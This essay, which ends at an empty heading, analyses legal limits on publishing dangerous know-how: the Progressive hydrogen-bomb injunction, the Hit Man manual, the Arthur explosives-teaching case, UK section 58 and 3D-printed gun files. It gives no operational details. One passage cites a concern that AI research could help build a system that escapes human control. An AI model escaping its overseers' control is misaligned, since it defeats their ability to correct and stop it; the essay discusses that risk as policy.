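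Ordinarily, a document becomes secret because an official decides to classify it. Restricted data is secret without any such decision, and as Mark and Scher explain in *Governing AI R&D* (2025), it need not come from the government. A professor's private calculations can qualify. Lawyers call such information "born secret", and the government considered Morland's manuscript born secret.

In seeking an injunction, the government also argued that facts already public could become secret once someone had "drawn together, synthesized and collated" them. Bostrom makes a similar point about the danger of gathering public facts, but he was describing a risk rather than asking a court to restrict publication.

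The magazine replied that it had revealed nothing new. Theodore Postol, who worked at Argonne National Laboratory, swore that any competent physicist could derive the article's contents from an encyclopedia entry by Edward Teller, one of the bomb's inventors. Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate in physics, swore for the government that the public literature did not contain the design. Bethe had been on the other side of such a dispute in 1950, when officials persuaded *Scientific American* to burn 3,000 copies of an issue because of his article about the hydrogen bomb.

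### Warren's reasons

Warren believed Bethe. He concluded that the article contained concepts vital to the bomb that he could not find in public sources, and that it described the weapon more fully and accurately than anything published before. He did not think anyone could build a bomb just by reading it, since that would take a large industry and many talented scientists, but he feared it would let a "medium size nation" move faster by steering it away from approaches that would fail. He pointed out that French physicists of the late 1930s had left an elementary step out of their account of the nuclear chain reaction, and that nobody in the field noticed for about a year.

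Warren also observed that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb, 26 years after the first American one exploded, and he took this as a sign that the information was hard to get. But a country may have no hydrogen bomb because it lacks plutonium or money, or doesn't want one.

The judge distinguished the case from that of the Pentagon Papers in three ways. Those papers were historical, the government had shown little harm from publishing them beyond possible embarrassment, and no statute like the Atomic Energy Act applied to them. He added that nobody needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy. Volokh considers a similar distinction, between speech relevant to policy and speech relevant to scientific or engineering questions, as one possible way to decide which crime-facilitating speech deserves less protection.

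Warren argued mainly from what he called the "disparity of risk". Wrongly stopping the article would seriously damage press freedom, but a later court could undo the mistake, whereas wrongly allowing it might help bring about a nuclear war, which nobody could undo. The argument has force, but it needs some estimate of how likely the war is. Without one, a judge could use it to suppress almost anything with a conceivable connection to nuclear weapons.

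The government claimed only that publication would substantially increase the risk that other countries would get the bomb, or get it sooner. Warren wrote in his opinion that the article "could possibly" give a country enough information to speed up its work. But in his formal findings he wrote that publication "will result in direct, immediate and irreparable damage", which is close to the test Justice Stewart had set in 1971. He never explained why the findings were more certain than the opinion. He compared the article to news of troop movements in wartime, although he was concerned about an unnamed government with years of work ahead of it, not an enemy ready to attack.

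Warren was reluctant to issue the order and first offered the parties mediation by two weapons scientists, two people from the media, and a lawyer or retired judge. The Federation of American Scientists had suggested a settlement and predicted that similar conflicts might arise over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA. The editors declined mediation. According to the New Zealand newspaper Press, in *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* (1979), their lawyer told the court that they would not compromise their First Amendment rights, and Warren said he had hoped to avoid what might become "a dangerous precedent".

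### How the secret got out

The injunction lasted about six months, and much of what it protected became public in that time. Dmitri Rotow, a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union, found a government report with detailed information on hydrogen-bomb design on the shelves of the Los Alamos library. The government said it had declassified the report by accident. In June Warren refused to lift the injunction, holding that such a mistake did not put the information in the public domain. That may be right as a matter of classification law, but a foreign agent could have read the report at the library regardless of why it was there.

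The lawsuit led to further disclosures. Scientists at Argonne complained in a letter to Senator John Glenn that government witnesses had in effect confirmed that Morland's design was right, which nobody could have learned from unclassified sources. The Department of Energy classified the letter, but a student newspaper in Berkeley printed it. Then Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby, described a design of his own in a letter to another senator. The government got an order to stop the student newspaper from printing Hansen's letter, but the *Madison Press Connection* published it on 16 September.

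The government then dropped its case. On 1 October, in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal without deciding whether the injunction had been lawful. *The Progressive* ran the article in November. A month later Morland published corrections, based partly on Hansen's letter and the report from the Los Alamos library. The attempt to suppress his article had therefore confirmed its content, drawn attention to it and helped him improve it.

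The communication scholar Richard Parker (2009) writes in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* that Warren's opinion still provides precedent for decisions about classified information. But Mark and Scher note that the opinion does not bind other courts, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on the born-secret doctrine.

### How much a document can teach

The government had already tested how far a newcomer could get using open sources. From 1964 to 1967, the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, ran the Nth Country Experiment, where "Nth" meant whichever country might get the bomb next. The laboratory wanted to see whether a few capable physicists "unfamiliar with nuclear weapons" could design one, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019).

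The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified records, describes the experiment. The laboratory chose David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished their doctorates, and added Robert Selden in 1965. They could read anything unclassified and get help with computer calculations. They had to communicate with their supervisors in writing, so that nobody's facial expression could give them a hint. They chose the more difficult of the two bomb types the United States used in 1945, partly because it was a more interesting problem, and had a final design after about three man-years of work. James Frank, an experienced weapons designer at the laboratory, told them that their bomb would have produced an explosion "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima".

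The historian Alex Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, thinks this result is much too thin as evidence that nuclear secrets no longer matter, although people often cite it for that claim. The laboratory's own reviewers, who had better computer codes, disagreed with some of the team's figures and thought its confidence in the expected yield was unwarranted. Censors have blacked out most of the rest of their critique. Frank told officials that the experiment was a success, but he was speaking for the laboratory that ran it, and his remark about Hiroshima comes from Dobson's recollection decades later. The experiment probably shows that strong physicists could get from the open literature to a plausible design on paper, but it doesn't show that the design would have worked.

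The team had designed an ordinary fission bomb, whereas Morland wrote about the hydrogen bomb, which needs a fission bomb to set it off. The team thought its design was credible without a test but saw "no way to design a credible thermonuclear explosive without testing". A government that learned the right idea from *The Progressive* would still have had to build and test weapons.

Frank gave a more general reason to doubt that documents are enough. After the Second World War, he said, many people believed that the secret of the bomb would fit on a few sheets of paper, but most technical people thought that passing on real understanding was much harder. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi developed this idea in a 1995 article on the "uninvention" of nuclear weapons. They argued that weapons design depends on tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and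 can't easily convey in writing. According to the National Security Archive's summary, designers need a feel for electronics and explosives, and they develop judgment through criticism from senior colleagues. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if the designers retired without training successors, the world would partly lose the ability to make the weapons, even if it kept all the blueprints.

This makes the article less dangerous than it seems, but it does not refute Warren, who was worried about countries that already had skilled scientists. Such a team may be missing only one fact. In 1940, physicists who feared a German atomic bomb held back a paper showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. According to a history of classification quoted by Mark and Scher, German scientists measured graphite incorrectly, gave up on it and turned to heavy water, which they could never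 get enough of. Morland's article might have saved another country from a similar mistake. But an amateur had found the central idea in six months, so a government that wanted it badly could probably have found it too.

### Who could use the article

Only a government could have used Morland's article, unlike Scanlon's nerve-gas recipe, which anyone with a kitchen could use. The Nth Country report estimated that plants to make plutonium would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, in 1960s dollars, and would need several hundred employees. The National Security Archive considers access to fissile material, the plutonium or enriched uranium in a bomb's core, the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons.

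A murderer with a can of gas makes one decision, perhaps in private, but a government that wants a hydrogen bomb has to stick to its decision for years while it builds reactors, hires scientists and tests weapons. Other governments have many chances to notice and to respond with threats, inspections or offers. Those chances don't make the eventual harm smaller, but they mean that suppressing an article is not the last defence against it.

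Terrorists are a more serious concern with fission bombs than with hydrogen bombs. Wellerstein recalls that the weapons designer Ted Taylor warned of nuclear terrorism in 1974, arguing that an explosion too small to interest an army would be large enough for a terrorist. Selden later said that a technically skilled group with a lot of resources could possibly build a nuclear weapon. Such a group would want the simplest bomb it could make from stolen material, so an article about hydrogen bombs would be little help.

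Warren's argument therefore depends on how much time the article would save a government. Suppose, for illustration, that it lets one country build a hydrogen bomb two years sooner, and that each year the country has the bomb, there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that it uses it and kills a million people. Publication then adds an expected 2,000 deaths. If the country could learn the design nowhere else, an injunction that delays publication by six months prevents 500 of them, which would be a strong reason to stop a magazine article. But if the country's scientists would have found the design themselves in the month the article was due to appear, the injunction prevents none. Warren found that publication could "materially reduce" the time some countries needed to build a hydrogen bomb, but he did not estimate by how much.

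Mark and Scher suggest that nuclear secrecy may have worked indirectly, since only nine states have nuclear weapons and no one else has been widely reported to possess them. Controls on plutonium and enriched uranium could explain this equally well.

### Secrets about the government itself

The most important objection to the injunction is that a government that decides what is too dangerous to print can also hide its own conduct. Nuclear weapons policy was among the American government's most consequential, and restricted data covers the weapons' use as well as their manufacture. Morland later complained that the Act had made an exception to the First Amendment for the only policy that had ever put the nation's survival at risk. He had some grounds for this. Officials had classified a congressman's questions, and then a letter in which scientists criticised the government's handling of the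 lawsuit. In 1953 the Soviet Union tested a device less advanced than a hydrogen bomb, but newspapers reported it as a hydrogen bomb, and secrecy kept American scientists from correcting them.

Defenders of restriction can answer that the danger is manageable if courts review the secrecy, the law limits it to narrow categories, and it is temporary. *Progressive* tested each of these safeguards.

Court review made some difference because the government had to give reasons, and Warren considered them in a published opinion. But he decided the case on written statements, without letting either side cross-examine the other's experts, and he rejected a proposal for an independent panel. The court heard the most sensitive evidence in closed session. Morland and the editors did not attend because they would have had to sign agreements restricting what they could publish, and their lawyers could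 not tell them what was said. A judge in this position can recognize when the government has no case, as the courts did with the Pentagon Papers, but will find it hard to tell when the government is exaggerating a technical danger.

The injunction was fairly narrow. It covered only the technical passages, and Warren pointed out that the magazine could still attack official secrecy as fiercely as it liked. The editors could reply that those passages were their evidence that secrecy had failed. The lawsuit weakens that reply, because it had already made public that a journalist without a clearance had found something the government considered vital. The statute's breadth is a bigger problem, since "all data concerning" the use of atomic weapons could include a great deal that voters need to know and that isn't needed to make a bomb.

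Time limits did the least to curb the secrecy. Warren kept his temporary order short, but the injunction was to last until a final judgment, and restricted data stays secret until an official declassifies it. When the National Security Archive published the Nth Country records in 2025, censors had removed even the list of unclassified publications that the physicists had read. The archive thinks that design information deserves special protection, but that the reviewers probably removed too much from one of the reports. Because of the redactions, the public still can't tell whether the experiment succeeded, which is some of the best evidence about whether the secrecy is worthwhile.

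The safeguards therefore address only part of the objection. They would work better under a law that covered only design details, not policy or official conduct, and required officials to justify each secret again after a fixed number of years. Congress could write such a law without making it easier to build a bomb.

### The Act as a model for AI research

Mark and Scher examine whether the United States could use the Atomic Energy Act as a model for classifying research on artificial intelligence. They worry that published methods could help criminals or hostile states, or help someone build a system that escapes human control. Congress would pass a new statute letting certain agencies classify such research, even when scientists outside the government produced it. Mark and Scher consider this sound policy but do not specifically endorse making it a priority.

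Mark and Scher acknowledge that an order enforcing the scheme would be a "classic prior restraint", so the government would have to meet Justice Stewart's test. They wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated destruction by AI comparable to the bomb's, and they doubt that speculative risks, even to human survival, would meet that test.

Evidence that AI can do great damage would solve only part of this problem. In 1979 everyone knew what a hydrogen bomb could do, and the parties disputed what one article would add. A court asked to suppress a paper on training methods would also have to decide what the paper would add, and its authors could argue, as *The Progressive* did, that other researchers already knew the method or would soon discover it.

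Enforcement would also be harder. A country that has read about the hydrogen bomb still needs plutonium, but Mark and Scher point out that the materials for AI development are much easier to get, and that people can share research from a personal computer. The government therefore has a stronger reason to keep dangerous methods secret, because fewer obstacles remain once they are out, but it is also less likely to succeed.

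## Manuals for murder and bomb-making

A manual on contract killing or homemade bombs can help a single reader with little money, unlike the hydrogen-bomb article. Two American cases about such manuals reached the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court. Nobody in either case asked a judge to block publication in advance. In one, relatives of murder victims sued a publisher for damages, and in the other, prosecutors charged an author who had also taught a customer in person.

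### A handbook for hired killers

In March 1993 James Perry murdered Mildred Horn, her eight-year-old son Trevor, and Trevor's nurse, Janice Saunders. Lawrence Horn, Trevor's father and Mildred's former husband, had hired Perry. Trevor was paralysed, and Lawrence stood to inherit the $2 million settlement the boy had received for his injuries.

Perry owned a 130-page book called *Hit Man: A Technical Manual for Independent Contractors*. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (full opinion on FindLaw), the appeals judges matched more than a dozen of his actions with passages in the book. He followed its advice on finding a client, taking an advance, preparing his weapon and covering his tracks. He still went to prison, although its author had promised that nobody would ever find out. The matches don't show how much the book helped him, since a killer could have thought of some of the steps himself.

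*Hit Man* gave readers reasons to kill as well as instructions. Its author claimed that a professional killer "fills a need in society", and told interested but hesitant readers that they were holding back because they did not know the rules. Scanlon's 1972 principle would not have protected the book, because the instructions went beyond persuasion.

The relatives sued the publisher, Paladin Press, for aiding and abetting the murders. Paladin then made a concession that Gillman, Graber and Whittington (2013) call surprising in their edited version of the opinion, *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises*. According to the online First Amendment reference work of MTSU, a Tennessee university, Paladin stipulated (accepted without requiring proof) that it intended criminals and would-be criminals to use the book, and knew they would use it to murder for hire. Paladin also accepted that the book had helped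 Perry, as the Southern Poverty Law Center's *Murder By the Book* explains. The only question left was whether the First Amendment protected the publisher anyway.

Volokh thinks this concession was a legal tactic, because Paladin wanted the court to dismiss the case before trial and could not dispute facts about its own state of mind at that stage. He believes the publisher actually wanted to make money and would have preferred that no reader kill anyone, if only to avoid legal trouble. If he is right, the judges based their ruling on a worse intent than the publisher had.

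The trial judge dismissed the case under *Brandenburg*, which protects advocacy of crime unless the speaker aims to produce imminent lawbreaking and is likely to succeed. Perry had bought the book a year before the murders, and it contained no call to kill anyone immediately. The judge called the book "morally repugnant" but concluded that it was not incitement, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press.

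The Fourth Circuit reversed this decision in 1997. Judge Luttig wrote that *Brandenburg* protects abstract advocacy because people need to be free to condemn their laws and officials in the strongest terms. He thought step-by-step instructions for murder had nothing to do with that freedom. Paladin's were so detailed that it was "as if the instructor were literally present" with the killer. On this reasoning, the year's delay made no difference because *Brandenburg* did not apply to such instructions.

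Many media organisations and civil liberties groups had urged the court to protect the book because they feared that the relatives' theory would make a broadcaster liable whenever a viewer copied a crime from a film. Luttig replied that a filmmaker will presumably never intend to help a criminal, whereas Perry had used *Hit Man* exactly as its publisher intended. He accepted that the First Amendment may sometimes rule out liability based on "mere foreseeability or knowledge" that someone could misuse information. But he refused to let a publisher escape liability just because it had addressed a wide audience. Otherwise, he argued, someone could publish plans for poisoning a city's water supply, admit that he hoped a reader would carry them out, and go unpunished.

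That answer reassures filmmakers more than it does publishers of technical books, whose only purpose may be to sell copies. The Supreme Court declined to hear Paladin's appeal, which left Luttig's ruling in place, as the European Audiovisual Observatory notes. Paladin settled with the families in 1999 and stopped selling the book, so no jury decided what its real purpose had been.

### What the speaker intends, knows or foresees

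A person who supplies instructions may want readers to use them to commit a crime, as Paladin said it did. He may not want a crime but know that a particular person he is talking to is planning one. Or he may know nothing about any particular reader but expect that, among many thousands, a few will misuse what he has written. In all three cases the harm follows a recipient's free choice, and it may be equally bad. But a speaker who knows his listener's plan can refuse to help that one person and still talk to everybody else, while an author with a mass audience can keep his work from a few unknown criminals only by keeping it from everyone.

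Volokh argues that an author's purpose is a poor ground for punishing published material, though it may look like the safest one because someone who hopes for a murder deserves little sympathy. An author may want to help criminals, but he may also want to make money, expose a weakness, entertain people or defy a censor, and his words will often fit several of these aims.

One of Volokh's examples is a bomb-making guide that appeared on two websites. Sherman Austin pleaded guilty to a federal crime in 2002, admitting that he had posted the guide to help people make bombs. David Touretzky, a computer scientist who said he had nothing but contempt for Austin's anarchism, then republished it so that the public could judge the prosecution. A would-be bomber could learn the same from either copy, but a law that depends on the publisher's purpose covers only Austin.

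Volokh also worries that jurors will assume the worst about people they dislike. He suspects this helped convict the socialist Eugene Debs, who criticised the draft during the First World War without clearly telling anyone to break the law. The risk is real, but it is smaller when the author has stated his purpose, as Austin did in his guilty plea. Criminal law is also partly concerned with blame, and purpose affects blame even if it doesn't change the danger.

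### Christopher Arthur's lesson

The Fourth Circuit's *United States of America v. Christopher Clark Arthur* (2025) is about a speaker who knew what one listener planned. Arthur ran a company that sold videos and manuals on fighting off a tyrannical government. In a manual on improvised explosives, he warned that some of the methods might be highly illegal and said he did not advocate using them to hurt the innocent.

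The FBI began investigating Arthur after a fatal incident in 2020 involving one of his customers, Joshua Blessed. Agents found six of Arthur's manuals in Blessed's home, along with fourteen live pipe bombs identical to those the manuals described. But the teaching charge against Arthur concerned a different customer, an FBI informant known as Buckshot, who paid him for a lesson.

Buckshot said agents from the ATF, the federal agency that enforces firearms and explosives laws, had visited his house and would probably return. He said he wanted "to be ready". Arthur told him he could stand and fight or be somewhere else. When Buckshot said he could not move, Arthur spent three hours teaching him to defend the house with explosives and other weapons. A jury convicted Arthur of the unlawful teaching and several weapons offences. He received 25 years in prison, including 20 for the teaching.

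The teaching charge came under section 842(p)(2) of title 18 of the United States Code, which contains two separate offences:

- Under paragraph (A), nobody may teach or demonstrate how to make or use an explosive, a destructive device or a weapon of mass destruction, or distribute information about making or using one, "with the intent that the teaching, demonstration, or information be used" to commit or advance a violent federal crime.
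- Under paragraph (B), nobody may teach or demonstrate these things to "any person", or distribute such information to any person, "knowing that such person intends to use" it for or in furtherance of such a crime.

Austin had pleaded guilty under paragraph (A), and the jury convicted Arthur under (B). On appeal, Arthur argued that (B) punished so much legitimate speech that no court should enforce it against anyone. He did not claim that the Constitution protected his own lesson. To win, he had to show that the paragraph's unconstitutional uses were realistic and far out of proportion to its lawful ones.

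Judge Steven Agee, writing for a two-to-one majority, rejected the argument. He classed Arthur's kind of teaching as speech integral to criminal conduct, which the First Amendment does not protect. This category comes from a 1949 Supreme Court case about unions that picketed a company to force it into an illegal agreement. It also covers conspiracy, perjury and extortion, which people usually commit by speaking or writing.

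Agee imagined that Buckshot had gone to Arthur for explosives instead of lessons. If Arthur had handed them over after hearing of a plan to kill federal agents, everyone would agree that he had taken part in the crime. Agee thought the lesson was "functionally no different", since Arthur taught Buckshot everything he needed to know to make the explosives himself. Scanlon had made a similar comparison between cans of nerve gas and handbills explaining how to make it.

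The comparison is persuasive, but Agee claimed more than he needed to when he wrote that Buckshot could not have committed his crime without Arthur's instruction. Judge Roger Gregory, who dissented, cited a 1997 Justice Department report that found detailed bomb-making instructions easy to get from reference books, the underground press and the internet. A man who has only had a lesson must still collect materials and make the explosives, so he is much further from an attack than a man who already has them. Still, a shopkeeper who sells a knife to a customer who has just said he plans to murder someone does wrong even if the shop next door sells knives too. Public availability matters more to how many crimes a ban will prevent than to whether Arthur did wrong.

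Gregory objected mainly that paragraph (B) requires only that the teacher know the listener intends a crime. A person usually aids and abets a crime only if he intends to help it succeed, and conspiracy, solicitation, extortion and perjury also require a criminal intention. Gregory thought it was new for the law to make speech criminal because of what the listener intends. Agee called the gap between knowledge and intention a "distinction without a difference" for First Amendment purposes, because the teacher deliberately gives help that he knows a criminal will use.

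One of Volokh's examples supports Agee. A burglar asks a retired friend how to open a particular safe. The friend begs him to give up the plan but explains the method anyway, out of loyalty. The friend doesn't want the burglary, yet he helps as much as an enthusiastic accomplice would, and no honest person would lose anything if he refused. Gregory is right that the listener's intention matters under paragraph (B), but the speaker is guilty only if he knows of that intention.

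Arthur's state of mind is also the only thing that made his lesson dangerous, because Buckshot was working for the FBI and was not going to attack anyone. Strictly speaking, nobody can know of an intention that doesn't exist, so a defendant might object that he only believed the recipient had one. Arthur did not raise that objection in this appeal.

Five weeks later, in *United States of America v. Ali Al-Timimi* (2026), three other Fourth Circuit judges vacated the judgment against an Islamic lecturer from Virginia who had urged a group of men to join LET, a militant group in Pakistan. The court found his exhortations too "vague and general" to meet the *Brandenburg* test (quoted in Virginia Lawyers Weekly, 2026). He gave no time frame and did not explain how the men should carry out his advice, although he did name someone who could put them in touch with LET. Al-Timimi, who mostly tried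 to persuade, may have hoped for violence more than Arthur did, but Arthur, who gave practical lessons, fared worse in court.

### The lecturer and the demolition manual

The most important objection to laws like paragraph (B) is that they will deter cautious teachers and publishers from sharing information. A physics lecturer may know she is innocent and still not want to explain herself to a jury.

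Gregory argued in his Fourth Circuit dissent that the wording of paragraph (B) makes this fear reasonable. The law covers information "pertaining to, in whole or in part, the manufacture or use" of an explosive. Courts have interpreted "explosive" to include gasoline, and one court has included methane released into the air. The law's subject matter therefore includes much ordinary chemistry and physics, so only the knowledge requirement protects the people who teach it.

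Gregory doubted that this protection was strong enough. He imagined a university lecturer preparing a talk on combustion who gets a letter from a likely attendee describing malicious plans, or notices someone in a T-shirt that suggests a liking for violence. He also imagined the publisher of a manual on using explosives safely in construction and demolition, who hears before publication that a potential reader might use the information to make weapons. Prosecutors can sometimes prove knowledge by showing that a defendant deliberately avoided learning the truth, as they have with a pharmacist who bought suspiciously cheap medicine. Gregory feared that they could prove knowledge the same way against the lecturer or the publisher. He thought many people would avoid lawful speech that might get them prosecuted, even if a jury would acquit them.

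Agee considered such scenarios unrealistic. He stressed that the speaker must know, when speaking, that a specific person intends to use the information for a violent crime. If a man sends a book on bomb-making to ten people and one of them later tells him about a planned attack, the sender has not violated paragraph (B), because he learned of the plan after distributing the book. Agee also thought that paragraph (A), which requires intent, applied more naturally to information sent to the world at large. He would have expected more cases if knowledge were as easy to prove as Arthur claimed, but this seemed to be one of the first prosecutions under paragraph (B) in 26 years.

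The point about timing does not help Gregory's lecturer, who gets the letter before her talk. But a T-shirt does not give her knowledge of anyone's plans. If the letter is credible, she can exclude its writer, tell the police, and give the lecture to everyone else, so the law's burden on her seems small.

The publisher has a harder problem, especially online. Volokh points out that if a newspaper learns that readers are misusing an article and leaves it on its website, it is still distributing the article, now with that knowledge. Suppose a man emails the publisher of the demolition manual to say that he will download it tomorrow and blow up a bank. The publisher can't easily stop him without taking the manual down for every builder who needs it. Agee wrote only that it was "not clear" that leaving material up would be a crime, and he was discussing a speaker who learns of a plan after the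 information has gone out. Congress could remove most of this uncertainty by limiting paragraph (B) to direct communication with a particular person, which would still cover Arthur's lesson.

Neither judge offered good evidence of how many people the law silences. The lack of prosecutions doesn't settle this, because even a rarely used law can frighten people, and Arthur's sentence may make it more frightening. But Gregory gave no example of a lecturer or publisher who had held back in those 26 years. His objection is a good reason to draft the law more narrowly, but a weaker reason to strike it down in a case about a man who taught a customer to prepare for a fight with federal agents.

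### Volokh's three exceptions

Volokh proposed a rule in 2005 that would protect most speech that makes crime easier, even when the speaker knows that somebody will misuse it. He would allow the law to restrict such speech in three situations:

- The speaker tells one person or a few people, knowing that they are likely to use the information for a crime.
- The information has almost no lawful use, even when the speaker publishes it to everyone. Volokh's examples are computer passwords and social security numbers.
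- The information could lead to extraordinarily serious harm, comparable to a nuclear attack or a plague, even if it also has valuable uses.

He is confident about the first exception and tentative about the other two, because he expects courts to have trouble drawing the lines.

Volokh explains why a mass audience matters by comparing two sellers of alcohol. One is a shopkeeper who sells it to a customer he knows is a child, and the other is a manufacturer who ships it to a college town. The manufacturer can be certain that some minors will drink it, but the law punishes only the shopkeeper. Volokh thinks publishing deserves at least as much tolerance as the manufacturer gets, because honest readers may need the details. For example, when the government proposes to record the marks that each gun leaves on its bullets, a critic may object that criminals can easily alter those marks. Few voters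 will believe him if he isn't allowed to explain how. Similarly, if librarians could not reveal subpoenas for their readers' records, the government would have less reason to avoid issuing abusive subpoenas.

Arthur's lesson clearly falls under the first exception. He taught one man, face to face, and the man had told him what the lesson was for. Volokh's rule does not require the speaker to want the crime, so it supports the majority's view that knowledge is enough.

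*Hit Man* is a harder case for Volokh. Paladin sold it to the public without knowing which readers were planning murders. A contract killing is terrible, but it does far less harm than a plague. That leaves the exception for information with almost no lawful use. Volokh denies that it applies because he thinks most readers were curious people or armchair adventurers, but the Fourth Circuit thought a jury could easily find that the book had virtually no value except to train murderers. Under Volokh's rule the families would probably have lost, even though Paladin had accepted that it wanted criminals to use the book.

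The table below applies the federal law on explosives and Volokh's rule to several publications. It omits *Hit Man* because the federal law covers explosives and weapons of mass destruction, not contract killing in general.

| What the speaker supplies | State of mind | Section 842(p)(2) | Volokh's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arthur's lesson | Knows one listener's plan | Crime under (B) | May be restricted |
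| Austin's website | Wants readers to make bombs for violent crimes | Crime under (A) | Probably protected |
| Touretzky's copy | Wants people to judge the prosecution | No crime | Protected |
| Chemistry textbook | Expects that a few readers will misuse it | No crime | Protected |
| Nerve-gas leaflet, from an author who wants no attack | Expects that a few readers will misuse it | No crime | Probably restricted, because of the scale of harm |

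The federal law does not cover the author in the last row, who merely foresees that strangers will make nerve gas. Paragraph (A) applies only if he wants an attack, and paragraph (B) only if he knows of a particular person who is planning one. Scanlon's misanthropic inventor might be guilty under paragraph (A) if he hoped that someone would use his recipe. Volokh's exception for extraordinary harm could cover both, since a recipe that lets anyone gas a crowd is dangerous whatever its author wants.

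This makes Volokh's rule better suited than the federal law to the rare publication that could help someone kill thousands. The rule is harder to accept for *Hit Man*, because satisfying curiosity about contract killing seems a poor reason to tolerate a book that helps even a few people commit murder. Volokh considers an exception for details whose only value is entertainment. He finds it plausible but rejects it, partly because novelists might become too cautious and partly because the benefits would be small.

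Volokh expects restrictions to bring only small benefits, for practical reasons. After the lawsuit drove *Hit Man* off the market, people posted copies online, and by 2005 anyone could find the text for free with a simple search. Many of those people only wanted to fight censorship, so a law against intentionally helping criminals would not reach them. A law against knowingly doing so might, but it would also threaten textbooks and newspapers, and it would not stop someone posting a copy from abroad. Volokh thinks that to have much effect, the government would have to make internet providers and search engines block the material, which would be far more intrusive than punishing Paladin.

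### Punishing readers

British law also allows prosecutors to charge people for having a manual. Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect, record or possess information of a kind likely to be useful to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism. In 2019 Parliament extended the offence to viewing such information online and raised the maximum sentence from 10 years to 15. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the reader planned an attack or wanted to help anyone else carry one out. Someone who buys a bomb-making manual may therefore be guilty in Britain before deciding whether to use it, although buying and keeping one is not a crime under the American section 842(p)(2).

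The courts have narrowed the offence. In *R v K* (2008), the Court of Appeal held that a document must offer practical assistance, and that merely encouraging terrorism is not enough. Section 58 therefore does not cover arguments for terrorism, although Parliament has made encouraging it a separate crime. In *R v G* (2009), the House of Lords excluded information that ordinary people use for everyday purposes, such as a train timetable.

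A reader also has a defence if he has a reasonable excuse, and Parliament specified in 2019 that journalism and academic research can qualify. Once he has produced some evidence of one, the prosecution must disprove it. But a harmless motive may not be enough. In *R v G*, one defendant, a prisoner with schizophrenia, said he had collected information about explosives to annoy the staff, and the Lords held that this could not be a reasonable excuse.

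Section 58 avoids some of the problems that Volokh found in suppressing *Hit Man*. The police can act against a dangerous reader in Britain before he has chosen a target, even if the publisher is anonymous or abroad. But the law also gives innocent readers a reason to avoid material they might want to understand. A student who opens a bomb-making manual out of curiosity, rather than for an article or thesis, may have to convince a jury that curiosity is a reasonable excuse. American law would not punish her for reading it, and Volokh counts such curiosity among the reasons to protect *Hit Man*.

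## Files for printing guns

A reader who buys a bomb-making manual still has to understand it and carry out the steps himself. With a printable gun file, a 3D printer does much of that work by building the object from a digital model, usually out of plastic. People have been able to download models of working guns since 2013. American courts have been considering for more than a decade whether sharing such a file counts as speech. In that time people have copied the files so widely that restricting them may no longer achieve much.

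### From the Liberator to New Jersey's law

Cody Wilson co-founded the Texas company Defense Distributed in 2012. According to von Sohsten's *Is Code Protected Speech?*, Wilson wanted to use technology to make the state's power to regulate firearms irrelevant. In May 2013 the company released files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol and the first working handgun made entirely by 3D printing. Within days the State Department ordered Wilson to take the files down. Officials considered the files technical data under the rules on arms exports. They regarded posting them on the open internet, where foreigners could read them, as an export that needed the government's approval in advance.

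Defense Distributed sued in 2015, arguing that the approval requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, refused to let the company post the files while the case continued. The majority reasoned, much as Judge Warren had about the hydrogen-bomb article, that nobody could recall the files once they were online, whereas a delay would harm the company's rights only temporarily. But unlike the article, which was unpublished when Warren ruled, the Liberator files had already been online.

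The dissenting judge thought the government was suppressing lawful, unclassified and publicly available information just by invoking national security, and complained that officials could refuse a licence for almost any reason without meaningful court review. The majority left open whether the files were speech. The government settled in 2018, agreeing to let the company sell its files to American customers. A State Department spokesman later said the Justice Department had advised settling because the government would probably have lost on First Amendment grounds.

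New Jersey then acted on its own. In July 2018 its attorney general threatened to sue Defense Distributed unless it stopped publishing the files for the state's residents to use. The company took them offline and for a few months mailed them to buyers on USB drives. In November the legislature made it a crime to distribute digital instructions that "may be used to program a three-dimensional printer" to make a gun or gun component, if the recipient is in New Jersey and is not a registered or licensed gun manufacturer. The law also forbids unlicensed people to print guns.

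This is a strict kind of tiered access, since it excludes even design students and safety researchers unless they have a manufacturer's licence. A distributor can also be guilty without knowing that the recipient plans a crime, whereas a teacher must know this to be guilty under the federal law on explosives. New Jersey can reply that an unlicensed resident who prints the gun commits a crime, whatever his purpose. But the law also keeps the file from residents who only want to study the design, which is not a crime.

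### What the machine changes

A printable file reduces the need for tacit knowledge. The designer has already worked out the shape of each part and the printer reproduces it, so the user can make the part without knowing why it has that shape.

People disagree about how much skill it still takes to print a gun. In a lawsuit quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *New California ghost gun lawsuit takes aim at company* (2026), San Diego County claims that anyone with a printer can make a working gun in less than nine hours. In another suit, San Francisco's city attorney and the state say a suitable printer sells for about $200 and a spool of plastic for $20 to $30. Both suits accuse businesses of supplying people who make guns, so the officials have a reason to make printing sound easy.

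Defense Distributed's lawyers, who have the opposite incentive, argue in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Blackman and Flores, 2026) that the files "do not self-execute" and that making anything from them takes further software, equipment, materials and human judgment. The company also distinguishes design files, which people use to study and alter a model, from manufacturing files, which it has described as ready to insert into a printer.

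Even if printing a gun were as easy as San Diego claims, the user would still have to decide to make it and then decide what to do with it. The printer does reduce how much he has to understand, which makes the file an even clearer example of supplying means than Scanlon's nerve-gas recipe. A reader has to take in the recipe to use it, and so learns some chemistry, whereas a file that goes straight from a website to a printer may teach nobody anything.

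### The functional-code test

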